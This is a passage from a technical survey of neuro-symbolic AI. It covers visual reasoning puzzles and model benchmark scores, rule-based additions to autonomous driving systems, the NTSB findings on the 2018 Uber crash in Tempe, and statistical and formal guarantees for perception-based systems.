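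Some tests require the system to find the rule itself. *V-LoL* (2023) adapts a classic problem by Ryszard Michalski, in which the task is to find what distinguishes trains going east from trains going west, such as "it has a short car with a roof". V-LoL renders the trains as realistic 3D scenes in the style of CLEVR, and its generator can turn any logic program into a new set of images. Symbolic learners such as Popper are well suited to Michalski's trains, but they need something to turn each picture into facts first. Neural networks can work directly from the pictures, but they may learn a coincidental pattern instead of the rule, as the image network did on CLEVR-Hans3.

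Bongard problems, which the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published around 1970, are harder to turn into facts. Six drawings on the left share a property that the six on the right lack, and the solver must state that property in words. In one problem, the left side has triangles and the right side has quadrilaterals. Other problems depend on symmetry or on which shapes are inside others, so no short list of concepts covers them all. Users of a system like Popper, who list the allowed concepts in advance, would have to write a new list for many of the problems. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) lists several later collections that use real-world images, including Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld.

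*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) combines two approaches to Bongard problems. A neural model uses its broad knowledge to reason in ordinary language about what the rule might be, and it writes programs with adjustable parameters to measure the geometry precisely. Together these help it choose among candidate rules. Unlike in NS-VQA, the neural model supplies the concepts, rules and programs, and only the measurement is exact.

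### How the strongest general models do on puzzles

General vision-language models now solve many of these puzzles without any special design. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, tested 21 models on 1,391 puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Some consist of abstract shapes and others show everyday objects and scenes. Twenty volunteers solved a sample of them. The last two columns are averages over five types of puzzle, three of which appear in the first columns:

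| | Matrix, abstract | Odd one out, abstract | Sequence, abstract | All abstract | All everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1% | 65.1% | 79.7% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1% | 60.4% | 27.8% | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 30.2% | 25.6% | 41.3% | 78.2% |
| People | 88.3% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 90.3% | 97.7% |

Models improved quickly on the matrices. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 29.8%, not far above guessing, and GPT-5.2 scored 44.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol came within about eight points of the human score, or three at a lower effort setting. All three companies have since released stronger models. Some of the abstract puzzles come from public exams. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues altered them, but the models may still have been trained on similar ones.

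On other tests, even the best models still misread the image itself. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six frontier models on 17 kinds of task, such as counting tangled loops or enclosed regions, with five examples of each. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the 85 examples and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Adding a logical reasoner would probably not have helped much, because it would have received the wrong number of loops.

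### Does scale make built-in structure unnecessary?

Ding and colleagues argue against hand-built logic because of the effort needed to adapt it. Moving NS-DR from CLEVRER to CATER, a test of tracking an object hidden under others, would require replacing the rules about collisions with rules about hiding and changing the detector's output to match. Ding's team applied Aloe to both tests without modifying it. The matrix scores support a broader version of this argument. General models went from near chance to near human level in about two years and, unlike PrAE, didn't require users to specify attributes or rules.

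Explicit computation still gives large gains on some tasks. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 with and without a tool for running code and manipulating images. On puzzles about rotated everyday objects, the tool raised o3's accuracy from 40.2% to 91.8%, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35.1% without it. On rotated abstract figures, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did better without the tool (84.8%) than o3 did with it (68.2%).

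The case for structure rests on generalisation, on needing less data and on being able to check the steps. Ke and colleagues argue that models which go straight from image to answer often exploit coincidences in their training data, and that more data and computing power bring smaller gains as a question requires more steps. The cleanest test of this is in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, where Chen, Vergari and Zhao kept a rule fixed and changed only the number of objects in the image. In one task, the image shows handwritten 0s and 1s, and the answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. The model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, received the rule in words. A random guess is right half the time:

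| System | 3 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on answers for 3 digits | 99.8% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| Model reads the digits, a language model applies the rule | 51.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Model reads the digits, a logic circuit applies the rule | 97.4% | 72.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, after training the model to read 3 digits | 99.8% | 90.5% | 83.8% |

The model trained on answers scored almost perfectly on XOR but failed when two digits were added to the row, so it had not learned XOR. Training the same model to read the digits did carry over to longer rows, and the circuit computed better answers from the better readings. The other two tasks, adding numbers and checking whether objects of the same shape have the same colour, gave similar results. Larger models read more accurately in all three tasks, but a model with 32 billion parameters still scored about 50%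 on XOR when it answered directly.

The circuit contained the exact rule, and Chen and colleagues had to compile a new circuit for each task. The test therefore supports using a separate reasoner when somebody can write the rule down, as in traffic law, but doesn't show whether one helps with puzzles that require finding the rule. It also didn't include the strongest models, which would probably compute XOR correctly once they had read the digits. If so, both designs would fail only when they misread the image.

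### Sending a model back to look again

The circuit runs once, on the vision-language model's output. A natural extension is a loop in which a solver checks the model's facts and answer against the rules, then returns any broken rules to the model, which processes the image again. Bortolotti and colleagues used a simple loop of this kind for formulas, returning syntax errors to the language model that wrote the formulas.

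A solver can detect two kinds of mistake. The first is an answer that does not follow from the facts, as when the model extracts 640 and 280 from an image but gives their sum as 910. The solver can correct this without rechecking the image. The second is a contradiction between facts, as when the model labels one traffic light both red and green. The solver can prove that something is wrong, but the image must be checked again to determine which colour to drop.

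The solver cannot detect a misreading that is consistent with its rules. If the model reads 640 as 540, the sum of 820 breaks no rule. In the addition task with the fewest digits, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model read both numbers correctly in 54.5% of the images, and the circuit gave the right sum in 54.6%. Nearly every error was therefore a misreading, and since any two numbers have a sum, the rules of addition would never have made the model reread an image.

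The strongest models make a different mix of mistakes, mostly in reasoning rather than description, which suits a checker better. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had models describe 209 puzzles about everyday objects before solving them, and compared the descriptions with ones that people had verified. The published percentages imply that Claude Opus 5 got 19 puzzles wrong but described 16 of them correctly, and that GPT-5.6 Sol got 25 wrong but described 21 of them correctly. In a matrix puzzle, a solver could test the model's proposed rule against the two complete rows and reject it if either row breaks it.

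The same solver would also have rejected some good answers. Claude Opus 5 described 30 puzzles incorrectly and still solved 27 of them, perhaps because it used details missing from its descriptions or because the errors did not matter. A solver given only the written descriptions would have worked from wrong facts in all 27.

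## What have hybrids achieved in driving?

In simulated traffic, a rule-based check on a trained driving model's commands has roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and fixed obstacles in unfamiliar scenes. With the check, the car drove more slowly, and it failed more often on familiar routes. Other ways of adding rules have produced gains that are small or hard to interpret. All of this evidence comes from simulators or recordings, not from cars on the road.

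In 2026, three teams added traffic rules to driving systems. One put the rules inside the planner that works out the car's path, one applied them to the finished command just before the car executes it, and one put them in the reward that trains the driving network. The ROAD-R rules constrained only the labels on a bounding box.

### How researchers score a driving system

An open-loop test compares the system's planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator, usually the open-source CARLA, so a bad turn changes what the cameras show next.

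The usual open-loop test uses nuScenes, a dataset of real driving filmed with six cameras. Researchers measure how far the planned path lies from the human driver's and how often the planned positions overlap another road user's bounding box.

The best-known closed-loop test, Bench2Drive, has 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around one dangerous situation. The success rate is the share of routes that a system completes without an infraction. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The penalties include 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes a route but does both scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*). The test towns also appear in the training data (*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, 2024).

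*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving systems in unfamiliar situations. It uses 100 pairs of routes. The routes in a pair share the same road and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a wall with a photograph of a road printed on it. Seven learned systems lost an average of 22.8% of their success rate on the unfamiliar routes. On the wall routes, the four strongest fell from nearly perfect scores to zero, including one with LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances and would have detected the wall.

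### Rules inside the planner

Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, put an answer set program in the middle of a neural planner. Their system, NS-Plan, works as follows:

1. A camera network detects the road users and turns each one into a fact that includes its category, distance, speed, heading, relative position and time to collision.
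2. A language model, Qwen3, receives the facts and writes three to six rules for this particular scene. Each rule suggests an action and a target speed from a fixed list, which has nine actions (such as yield and emergency_stop) and six speeds. A checking program sends any formatting errors or contradictions back to the language model.
3. Clingo, an ASP solver, applies these rules together with fixed safety rules. If the suggestions conflict, emergencies outrank precautions, and precautions outrank legal compliance and efficiency. The solver returns one action and one speed.
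4. The planning network uses this decision to produce a path for the next few seconds.

A rule from step 2 might look like this:

```
suggestion(emergency_stop, zero, emergency) :-
    object(I, pedestrian, D, S, H, front, A, T), T < 2.
```

One rule suggests an emergency stop if a pedestrian in front is less than two seconds from a collision. If another rule suggests driving on at normal speed because the light is green, the solver discards that suggestion.

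In step 4, the decision changes the path in two ways. It shifts the numbers from which the network works out the path's shape, and it adjusts the starting speed in a simple physical model that treats the car as a bicycle. In that model, the car's heading changes at a rate of

v × tan(δ) / L

where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. At 10 m/s, with a steering angle of 5° and 2.7 metres between the axles, the car turns by about 19° per second. The network then adds a small learned correction to the resulting path.

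This step does not force the planned path to follow the solver's decision. Training penalises a mismatch between the network's features and that decision, but the network can still plan a path that keeps moving after the solver decides on an "emergency stop". The priorities therefore strictly constrain the decision but only influence the car's movement. The checking program also cannot detect a rule that is well formed but wrong.

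Wei and AbdAlmageed tested the parts separately on nuScenes, starting from MomAD, a neural planner from *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025):

| Version | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| MomAD | 0.60 m | 0.09% |
| With the bicycle model | 0.58 m | 0.11% |
| With the solver | 0.49 m | 0.11% |
| With both (NS-Plan) | 0.48 m | 0.08% |

The solver accounts for nearly all of the improvement in distance, but on its own it did not reduce collisions. The full system's collision rate, averaged over three training runs, was 0.07% ± 0.01%. That is 0.02 percentage points lower than MomAD's rate, or one fewer collision per 5,000 planned positions. SparseDrive, an older neural planner, had a rate of 0.08%.

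NS-Plan did much better than MomAD on a subset of scenes with turns, with a collision rate of 0.07% against 0.32%. The solver chose something other than staying in lane about six times as often there, so the logic had more to contribute. But the separate tests of the solver and the bicycle model covered only the full collection, so either could be responsible for the gain.

### What recorded driving cannot show

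An open-loop test uses recorded drives, so the other road users do not react to the planned path, and each new plan starts from where the human driver was. If a planner drifts 20 cm to the right every half second, its error in this test stays at 20 cm. In a simulator, the car would be two metres off course after five seconds unless it corrected itself.

Wang and colleagues compared seven planners on both kinds of test and found no significant correlation between distance from the human's path and driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that a small network given only the car's own motion, without images, could match the best planners on nuScenes. The 18% reduction in distance is therefore weak evidence that NS-Plan drives better.

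Newer open-loop scores that measure collisions, progress and whether the car stays on the road are more useful. One such score ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive did. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, the most cautious of the eight, which ranked third in the open-loop test and fifth in Bench2Drive's simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for slow driving.

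NS-Plan also improved modestly on MomAD in the simulator. On Bench2Drive it raised the driving score from 47.9 to 50.2 and the success rate from 18.1% to 21.8%, or about eight more routes out of 220. The test covered only the complete system, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the logic from that of the bicycle model.

Scores in this range are also weak evidence of driving skill. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a program that ignored every sensor and followed the route at a constant 5 m/s. It scored 48.6 on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, within five points of UniAD and VAD, two widely cited neural planners. They also found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes replaces a system's steering with its own. Without this substitution, UniAD's score on the subset fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. Wei and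 AbdAlmageed followed the protocol used for MomAD, so the same substitution may have affected both of their scores.

Speed is another obstacle. The solver takes 2.5 milliseconds per frame, but the language model takes about one second to write the rules. For the nuScenes test, Wei and AbdAlmageed ran the language model on every frame and left its time out of the reported speed. In the simulator, they updated the rules every 1.5 seconds and ran the solver ten times a second on new facts. A car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. If something unexpected appears in that time, the solver can use only the fixed safety rules and the rules the language model wrote for the earlier scene.

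### A guard on the finished command

A guard is a rule-based component that checks a driving command just before execution and changes it if a rule forbids it. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added a guard to TFv6 without retraining it. TFv6 is a network that drives from cameras, LiDAR and radar. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) had trained it to imitate a rule-based expert in CARLA, and it reached a driving score of 95 on Bench2Drive.

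The guard has five rules: do not hit anything on the planned path, keep to the speed limit, stop for red lights, give way to pedestrians, and do not steer too sharply for the current speed. Its facts come from radar readings and from TFv6's intermediate outputs, such as detected objects, an overhead map and the planned path.

A command consists of two numbers, u, which runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and s, the steering. Each rule limits either u or s based on the scene.

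**The stopping-speed limit.** A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). To stop within a distance d, its speed must therefore be no higher than

v_stop = √(2 × a × d)

Suppose there are 20 metres left before a red light, after subtracting a safety buffer, and the guard assumes braking at 5 m/s². Then v_stop is √200, or 14.1 m/s (51 km/h). The rule converts the difference between this and the current speed into a limit on u:

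u ≤ (v_stop − v) / v_comfort

The constant v_comfort sets how strongly the guard reacts. If it is 5 m/s, a car at 12 m/s may use up to 43% throttle, while a car at 16 m/s must apply at least 37% brake. If the second car is still travelling at 14 m/s with 10 metres left, v_stop has fallen to 10 m/s and the rule requires 80% brake.

At exactly 14.1 m/s, the limit still allows the car to coast, although the car would have to brake at the full assumed rate from that point to stop in time. The limit becomes stricter as the distance shrinks, but the guarantee holds only if the buffer is large enough and the car can brake harder than assumed.

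For red lights, the guard also uses the detector's confidence, so a weakly detected light restricts the command a little. In the street scene, the red light detected with a confidence of 0.45 could therefore slow the car.

**Obstacles on the path.** The collision rule uses a stopping distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. If the vehicle ahead is moving in the same direction, the required gap is

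d_safe = v²/(2a) − v_ahead²/(2a_ahead) + v × t

The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is the distance the vehicle ahead would cover while braking, and t is the delay before the brakes act. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, both brake at 5 m/s², and the delay is half a second, the gap must be 22.5 − 10 + 7.5 = 20 metres.

The rule applies only to obstacles within a corridor around the planned path, so the guard doesn't brake for every parked car. One of its two detection channels uses radar alone to find solid objects of any kind, which is how the guard stopped for the wall with the printed road.

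**The nearest allowed command.** If the proposed command x₀ breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the allowed command x that minimises

½ × ‖x − x₀‖²

which is half the squared distance between the two. Because every rule limits only one of the two numbers, this amounts to cutting each number back to its limit. Suppose TFv6 proposes 60% throttle with a slight turn, (0.6, 0.1), and the limits are u ≤ −0.37 and steering between −0.3 and 0.3. The guard sends (−0.37, 0.1), which brakes the car and leaves the steering alone. If several rules limit u, the strictest one decides.

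These are the Fail2Drive results, in percent except for the driving score:

| | Familiar: driving score | Familiar: success | Unfamiliar: driving score | Unfamiliar: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 90.2 | 93.3 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| TFv6 with the guard | 86.7 | 92.3 | 80.0 | 81.3 |

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report a 15% gain in success on unfamiliar routes, relative to TFv6's own rate. The absolute gain is 10.6 percentage points, or about 32 of the 300 runs (100 routes, three times each). They took TFv6's figures from the public leaderboard and ran only the guarded version themselves, so some of the difference could come from variation between runs, though probably not much.

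Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The pedestrian drop was only from 19 runs to 9, so it is less certain than the drop for fixed objects, from 45 runs to 23.

The guard made driving slower. The share of routes with a minimum-speed infraction rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 points. These infractions cannot count as failures in the success rate, because 81.3% of the guarded runs succeeded while 92.0% included one. The success rate therefore favors the guard.

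On Bench2Drive, the guard lowered TFv6's route success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues regard the drop as a trade-off of cautious safety margins and argue that tests should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. The distinction is fair for a car that waits too long at a crossing, but a car that brakes without reason in fast traffic can cause a collision.

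The guard can only restrict what the network proposes. In one case, TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard allowed no command that would have followed this path, so it stopped the car until time ran out. A planner that understood the situation might have waited and then gone around.

### Traffic rules as a training signal

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, used rules to train a vision-language-action model, which is a vision-language model that also outputs driving commands. They turned parts of the UK Highway Code into three checks:

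- **Safe speed (Rule 125).** Road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility each give a speed threshold, and the lowest one applies. If the layout allows 50 km/h, rain 40 and nearby pedestrians 30, the limit is 30.
- **Following distance (Rule 126).** A normal stopping distance is multiplied by the largest of several factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle type. With a distance of 25 metres and factors of 1.2 for traffic and 2 for a wet road, the car needs 50 metres.
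- **Priority (Rule H).** In certain situations, such as a pedestrian waiting to cross a road into which the car is turning, the command must make the car slow down.

A separate, frozen vision-language model extracts facts such as "wet road" from the image, and a logic program uses them to determine which checks apply. The driving model first learns to copy an automated expert in CARLA, then trains with reinforcement learning. For each image, the training program samples four candidate commands and uses the bicycle model to predict where each would take the car. Each candidate gets +1 for every applicable check it passes and −1 for every one it fails. The reward is the average of these scores plus a small bonus for passing, minus the squared difference from the expert's command.

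If three checks apply and a candidate passes two, the average is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33 and the bonus is 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.03. With a squared difference of 0.04, the reward is about 0.33.

On about 3,600 test images, the pass rate rose from 92.9% after imitation alone to 97.6% with the best of three reinforcement-learning methods. The most important change was in the priority check, which, whenever it applied, the model always failed after imitation alone and always passed after reinforcement learning. On icy roads, its pass rate for safe speed rose from 43.6% to 100%, which suggests that the expert it imitated drove too fast on ice. The pass rate for following distance improved much less, from about 87% to 90%.

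This is the least convincing of the three designs so far, because the same checks, using facts from the same frozen model, supply both the reward and the test score. If the frozen model misses a child at the kerb, the priority check does not apply, so the driving model is neither trained nor tested on slowing down for that child. The tests also used stored images, so the driving model's commands never affected what it saw next.

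Slowing down also makes all three checks easier to pass, and nothing in the reward encourages progress except the penalty for departing from the expert. The best method braked in 38.7% of the straight-driving cases, compared with about 30% for the other two, so its high pass rate may partly reflect general caution.

Another result supports this. Dagda and colleagues retrained the model three times, leaving a different rule out of the reward each time, and concluded that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour. Without the priority rule, the rate of priority violations rose from 0% to 6.1%. But it also rose to 5.4% without the safe speed rule and to 4.4% without the following distance rule, so giving way seems to depend on all three.

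### Turning traffic law into logic

The Highway Code advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions, but the thresholds and factors in the three checks are Dagda and colleagues' own interpretation. For example, they apply only the largest factor, so fog on a wet road requires no more distance than the worse of the two would alone, and a court might disagree with that.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to write traffic law as logic. Many use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, because most driving rules concern a sequence of events. Some versions also measure by how much a rule is met or broken. If the law requires a gap of 50 metres and the smallest gap during a manoeuvre is 46, the rule gets a value of −4.

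Someone still has to choose the 50-metre distance, because German law requires only a "sufficient" one. Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts to make this precise, using court rulings and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h that gives 50 metres, or 1.8 seconds of driving. Other researchers have derived such numbers from recordings of human driving.

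Traffic rules with exceptions are harder to handle. For example, a driver may not cross a solid line except to pass a broken-down vehicle carefully. Manas and Paschke use a base rule with layers of exceptions, so that a monitoring program can tell a justified violation from an ordinary one.

Rules can also conflict. Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance, so that avoiding harm to pedestrians comes before traffic law, and traffic law comes before local custom. NS-Plan's three levels are a simple version of this idea.

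Some driving problems come more from human habits and varying laws than from logic. Human drivers often go slightly over the speed limit, and at a four-way stop they creep forward to show they intend to go. A car that never creeps forward might wait forever. Laws also vary: turning right on a red light is legal in most US states but illegal in some other countries. A language model could look up and interpret the local law during the drive, but it might misread an exception. Manas and colleagues describe a safer alternative, in which legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English that a program translates into logic.

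Most projects cover only a small part of the law. The guard has five rules and the Highway Code project has three checks. Saz and colleagues extracted 152 rules from the California Driver Handbook but tested them in only ten simulated scenes.

### Comparing the three designs

| | NS-Plan | Guard | Highway Code reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | Before the network plans a path | After the network proposes a command | Only during training |
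| Who writes them | A language model, for each scene, plus fixed safety rules | Researchers | Researchers |
| Can the car still break them? | Yes, the path can depart from the decision | Only if a detection or a braking assumption is wrong | Yes |
| Strongest result | About eight more Bench2Drive routes out of 220 | 10.6 points more success on unfamiliar routes | From never to always giving way, on stored images |
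| Main cost | About a second to write rules | Slow driving, more failures on familiar routes | Possibly too much braking |

The evidence is best for the guard. It was tested in closed loop, the same driving network was run with and without it, and every change to a command can be traced to a rule. It is also the only one of the three that puts a hard constraint on what the car does.

On Bench2Drive, NS-Plan succeeded on 21.8% of routes and the guarded TFv6 on 94.8%. The gap already existed before anybody added rules, when MomAD succeeded on 18.1% and TFv6 on 99.0%. NS-Plan also uses only cameras, while TFv6 adds LiDAR and radar. These results are therefore not evidence that a guard works better than logic in the planner.

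Their training data also differed. NS-Plan learned from Bench2Drive's base set, which has 1,000 clips (*Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). The full set has 10,000 (*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). TFv6 learned from a large separate dataset, recorded with an expert that Nguyen and colleagues had redesigned to be easier to imitate. Sensors are probably not the main reason for the gap, because two camera-only neural systems, HiP-AD and SimLingo, have reached 69.1% and 67.3%.

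Comparing each system with its own baseline is fairer but also has limits. MomAD failed on more than 80% of the routes, so almost any sensible addition could help it. TFv6 failed on only 1%, so the guard had little to fix.

Fail2Drive compares rules and learning more directly. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested two planners that received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, so neither depended on a detector. PlanT 2.0, which learned from examples, succeeded on 85.0% of the familiar routes and 58.0% of the unfamiliar ones. PDMLite-F2D, which follows hand-written rules, succeeded on 97.0% and 95.3%. The comparison favors the rules, because the researchers had extended them to handle the new scenes. But it does show that accurate object positions were not enough for the learned planner. At one kind of roadworks, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when the traffic cones were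 gone, although it still received the exact position of the large warning sign.

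## What happens when the detector is wrong or the rules do not cover the case?

A hybrid can make a bad decision because the detector reports something false, no rule covers the case, or someone has tampered with the system. False reports and a missing rule both played a part on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

### The crash in Tempe

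The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the software's second-by-second record in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software was not a research hybrid, but it worked much like a pipeline. A perception stage labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and fixed rules used the label to predict where the object would go:

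- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane.
- An "other" object would stay where it was.
- If an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

This is how the software labelled the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
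| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her for more than five seconds. But the software needed her earlier positions to work out that she was walking towards the car's lane, and it ignored them whenever her label changed. The third rule would do little harm if the labels were always right, because a real vehicle never turns into a bicycle.

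The software also had no rule for assigning a destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could use their speed to predict a crossing if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this gap as the reason the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

Uber had limited the software's braking to a maximum of 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second. Under these limits, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum, and the car needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. When the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. A correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room to stop.

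The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then the software could no longer prevent the collision within its limits, so by design it only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

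Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and to brake without the pause. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version included other changes, so the simulation does not show which change mattered most. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

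Volvo ran a separate simulation of the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. With ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Why a guarantee depends on the facts

The Tempe car could have hit the woman even if engineers had proved that it stops for every pedestrian in its list of facts, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

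Such a proof shows only that the car acts safely if the facts are true and the rules fit the situation. An unsafe action therefore requires a false fact or an unsuitable rule, which gives an upper limit on how often it can happen:

P(unsafe action) ≤ P(a relevant fact is false) + P(the rules do not fit)

If the detector gets all the relevant facts right in 98% of situations and the rules fit 99% of them, the proof guarantees safe actions in at least 97%. The true figure may be higher, because many errors are harmless. The guard on driving commands also depends on correct detections and rules that fit the situation.

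Proving that the detector's facts are true is much harder than proving that the rules hold. Nobody can write down in logic which pixels make up a pedestrian, which is why the system needs a detector. According to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), guarantees about neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a lack of meaningful intermediate descriptions connecting perception to a system's behaviour. Researchers have therefore tried to limit the detector's errors statistically, or to prove something narrower about the network and the rules together.

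### Limiting errors statistically

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs a collection of labelled images that the network did not train on:

1. For each labelled image, compute an error score, for example 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores. With 99 images and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
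3. For a new image, keep every answer with an error score of at most 0.7, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the network gives a traffic light 0.55 for red, 0.35 for green and 0.10 for amber, the prediction set is {red, green}. A cautious controller would stop.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) apply this to hybrids in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*. Their method, COCOCO, builds a set of possible concept combinations and a set of possible answers, then removes from each set anything that the rules do not link to a member of the other. In the street scene, if the concept set is {pedestrian only, neither} and the answer set is {stop}, COCOCO removes "neither" because it leads to "go", which is not in the answer set.

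Using the rules to prune two prediction sets makes them smaller, but it can also remove the true answer from one set if the other set was wrong. If each original set has at least a 90% probability of containing its true answer, and the rules are correct and complete, each final set has at least an 80% probability of containing its true answer.

On chest X-rays, where the answer is the number of symptoms present, DeepProbLog's single best guess had all the concepts right 47% of the time. COCOCO, which gives a set of possible combinations, included the right one 83% of the time, with an average of 2.9 combinations per set. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the digit task designed to cause reasoning shortcuts, the sets needed about 12 of the 100 possible digit pairs to include the right one 90% of the time. A user who gets 12 pairs can see that the system is unsure of the digits, even when its sums look correct.

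Incomplete rules weaken the guarantee. In one test, dogs and horses had identical attributes, as did cars and trucks, so no rule could tell either pair apart. The guarantee for the answers fell from 80% to 62%, although the sets still contained the right answer 89% of the time. Listing the combinations can also become a bottleneck when there are many concepts, as Bortolotti and colleagues note for BDD-OIA, the dashcam collection with 21 concepts.

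The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the labelled ones. A set calibrated on clear days has no guarantee at night. The fixed thresholds that Taylor and colleagues tested missed about a third of the objects at night. The 90% is an average over all images, so errors may still be concentrated in the rare images that matter most.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses such limits to check whether a vehicle's motion is safe. The method treats the network's estimate of, say, the car's position as the true position plus an error. It uses recorded runs to work out how large the error can get, then calculates every state the car could reach with errors up to that size. If none of these states is unsafe, the car stays safe with the chosen probability.

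The limits have to hold at every step of a run. With the simplest method, 95% confidence over 100 steps requires 99.95% at each step, which makes the limits too wide to be of much use. Geng and colleagues got tighter limits by setting them separately for different states, since a camera's image may blur at high speed, for example. They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated control task, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Neither test involved recognising pedestrians or traffic lights.

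### Verifying the network and the logic together

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, set out to prove that small changes to an image cannot make a system break its rules. In their driving example, one network scores red_light and car_in_front, and another chooses between accelerating and braking. Both receive the same dashcam image. There are two rules:

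red_light ∨ car_in_front ⇒ brake

accelerate ⇔ ¬brake

As in DeepProbLog, a compiler turns the rules into an arithmetic circuit, which here computes the probability that the rules hold:

P = brake + accelerate × (1 − red_light) × (1 − car_in_front)

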